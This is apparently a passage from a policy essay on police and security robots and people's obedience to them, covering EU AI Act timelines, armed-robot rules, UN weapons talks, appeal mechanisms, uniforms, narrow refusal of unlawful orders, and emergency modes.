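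A traffic robot might still be covered, because the list also includes AI "safety components" in the management of road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Directing cars through a junction seems to fit. But the provider determines the intended purpose, and systems meant only for convenience or efficiency don't count. A manufacturer could try to keep its robot off the list by selling it as a way to ease congestion.

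The amendment also postponed many of the duties. The table shows when the relevant parts of the Act apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative and deceptive systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, with exceptions for policing | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and other duties for the listed high-risk uses, including policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
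| The same duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same unchanged model under the old rules. A police force could therefore keep buying that model after December 2027, but it would have to make its machines comply with the new duties by August 2030.

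Once the oversight duties apply, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The police will have to assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. That person works for the police, however, and the Act does not require a stop button for the public. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, which may help someone contest a decision later but not while a robot is blocking her way.

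### Armed robots and the UN talks

American limits on police robots deal mainly with weapons. In 2016, Dallas police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) reports that American police had never before deliberately used a robot to kill. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and it made no decisions of its own.

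In 2022 San Francisco's legislators approved a policy that would have let police kill with robots, then reversed themselves within days after a public outcry. Police in Oakland dropped a similar plan. San Francisco held a vote because a 2021 California law requires police to get approval from local elected officials for certain military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles. When Isaacs and colleagues surveyed the rules in September 2023, they found a federal ban on armed drones, seven states with their own laws on them, and very little regulation of robots on the ground. Legislators in New York and California were then considering bills to restrict armed robots.

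Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers have pledged not to arm their robots. The pledge doesn't bind their competitors, and Isaacs and colleagues mention that another company, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot with a gun.

The international talks are even further from ordinary policing. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. The conference chair said 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The countries did not commit to binding rules, and any one of them can block a result because the conference decides by consensus.

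These talks take place under a treaty on weapons in armed conflict. As amended, the treaty does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances, so even a strict new protocol might not cover a robot that police send to a demonstration. Most of the American limits don't cover unarmed robots either, although such a robot could make people do a good deal against their will if officers were ready to arrest anyone who refused.

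### Robots that admit doubt

A robot could state how reliable its directions are likely to be. If it announced that the exit it recommended was probably clear but that one of its sensors had failed, people with better information could use their own judgement. The evacuation experiments came close to testing this, with discouraging results. People still followed a robot after hearing that it had broken down, and a well-timed apology made them more willing to follow one that had made a mistake.

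Neither test settles the matter, because people heard about the breakdown before the emergency, not while they were choosing an exit, and a robot's apology and promise to do better are appeals for trust. A better test would have the robot give a specific reason it might be wrong as it gives the order. Researchers would also need to vary whether the robot was right, because a warning that made people ignore good directions as often as bad ones would be useless.

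### A name to check and a person to call

Police could make every robot display the name of the officer in command. This would make it easier to complain, but it might also increase obedience, since people seem more willing to comply when they know an official deployed the robot. That is fine if the officer is real, but an impostor could make the fraud more convincing by displaying a made-up name.

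People therefore need a way to check the name. American rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and the location of their control station. A ground robot could do the same, and a police website could confirm which officer sent it and what she told it to do. None of the obedience experiments tested such a check, and many people in a hurry might not use it.

Letting people talk to an officer who can cancel the order would be more useful. The number of officers needed depends on how many people appeal. Hangzhou's robots gave about 2,300 warnings a day over the summer. If one person in 20 appealed and each call took three minutes, the city would need less than six hours of an officer's time a day. If half appealed, it would need more than 57 hours, or at least eight officers on eight-hour shifts, and probably more at rush hour.

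The officer also has to be able to judge the order. Joh warns that a human "in the loop" may mean little if nobody can see how the machine reached its conclusion. An officer who sees only the words "violation detected", and not the video showing whether the wheel was over the line, will probably back the robot. Surveys suggest that even minimal human review makes automated decisions seem fairer, so a police force could gain most of the perceived fairness of an appeal line without giving its staff the time or power to overrule the robots. Publishing how often staff overrule them would make this harder to hide.

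Lawmakers could also leave people some room to disobey. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a robot might ticket a car in a no-standing zone only after 15 minutes, or ticket only repeat offenders. They add that penalties may need to change when machines catch nearly every offender. If one offender in ten is caught, a $100 fine costs offenders an average of $10 per offence, so if robots caught every offender, a $10 fine would deter people about as much.

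### Uniforms and human likeness

Limiting how human robots look would probably do little to help people refuse their orders, since students in the radar study obeyed a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner for as long as a humanoid. But appearance matters in other ways. Isaacs and colleagues point out that robot dogs can have an ugly meaning in some Black communities, because slave hunters used dogs and the police in Birmingham, Alabama, set them on civil rights protesters.

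A rule on uniforms seems more promising, because a uniform signals that the robot is acting for someone with legal powers, though nobody has properly tested how a uniform affects people's obedience to a robot. In England and Wales it is an offence to impersonate a police officer, but the wording concerns a person who falsely suggests that he himself is one. It may not cover someone who sends out a robot in police markings, since he is suggesting that the robot is an officer. A court might convict him anyway, but it would be simpler to ban the markings on any machine the police do not control.

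### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* describes a rule that lets a robot refuse instructions that could cause harm. The rule is too broad for police work, where almost any order could harm someone. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a military robot should refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful. This test is narrower and close to one that soldiers already face.

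A robot's power to refuse orders should be narrow, because if unlawful orders are rare, even a low error rate could make most of its refusals wrong. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and a robot correctly refuses nine of them but also refuses 1% of the lawful ones. Only nine of its roughly 109 refusals, or 8%, would be right, and commanders would soon get used to overriding it. They would take a refusal more seriously if the robot refused only flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and sent doubtful ones to a second officer.

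Researchers have tested whether language models refuse abusive requests, but not whether police robots do. Even models that refuse openly abusive requests can fail to detect abuse in work that looks routine. An owner who controls the system can also remove its rules, so refusal is a better safeguard against a rogue officer than against a government that chooses its own software.

### Rescue robots and guard robots

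People should usually follow a rescue robot at once, but they should be able to question a guard robot. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that what is appropriate for an AI system depends on its social role, much as a boss may give an employee orders but not the other way round. Stopping to check an order is also usually more dangerous during a rescue than when dealing with a guard.

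If a robot's orders are wrong 5% of the time and checking always reveals the mistake, checking is worthwhile when obeying a wrong order would do more than 20 times as much harm as the delay. In a fire, a minute's delay could kill, and obeying a wrong order would hardly ever be 20 times worse than that. Checking a guard robot's request for an identity document takes a minute, but giving the document to a thief could cause weeks of trouble.

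One rule could cover both ordinary use and emergencies if it treated an emergency as a separate mode, signalled by its own light and sound. In ordinary use, the robot would have to give a reason, show who sent it and put people through to an officer if they asked, and nobody could be punished for asking. In an emergency, it could skip these steps and just tell people where to go. But it could not demand documents or detain anyone, and choosing a different exit would not be an offence.

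The police could abuse such a rule by declaring an emergency whenever they wanted to clear a square. Inside a building, the robot could be restricted to entering emergency mode only when the fire alarm goes off. Outdoors there is often no independent signal, so a named officer would have to declare the emergency, and someone outside the police would have to review the decision afterwards. The hardest case is a bomb threat at a demonstration, where the same order may save lives and end a lawful protest. The review would come too late to restore that protest, but it could discourage false alarms by making them risky for the officer who declares them.

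People who get used to arguing with robots might also argue with one in a fire. Researchers could test this by repeating the staged fire with a robot that had first given every participant an ordinary order and invited half of them to question it. They would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 80% in the share who followed the robot out. If the invitation made people less likely to follow the robot, ordinary orders and evacuation guidance should probably come from machines that are easy to tell apart.
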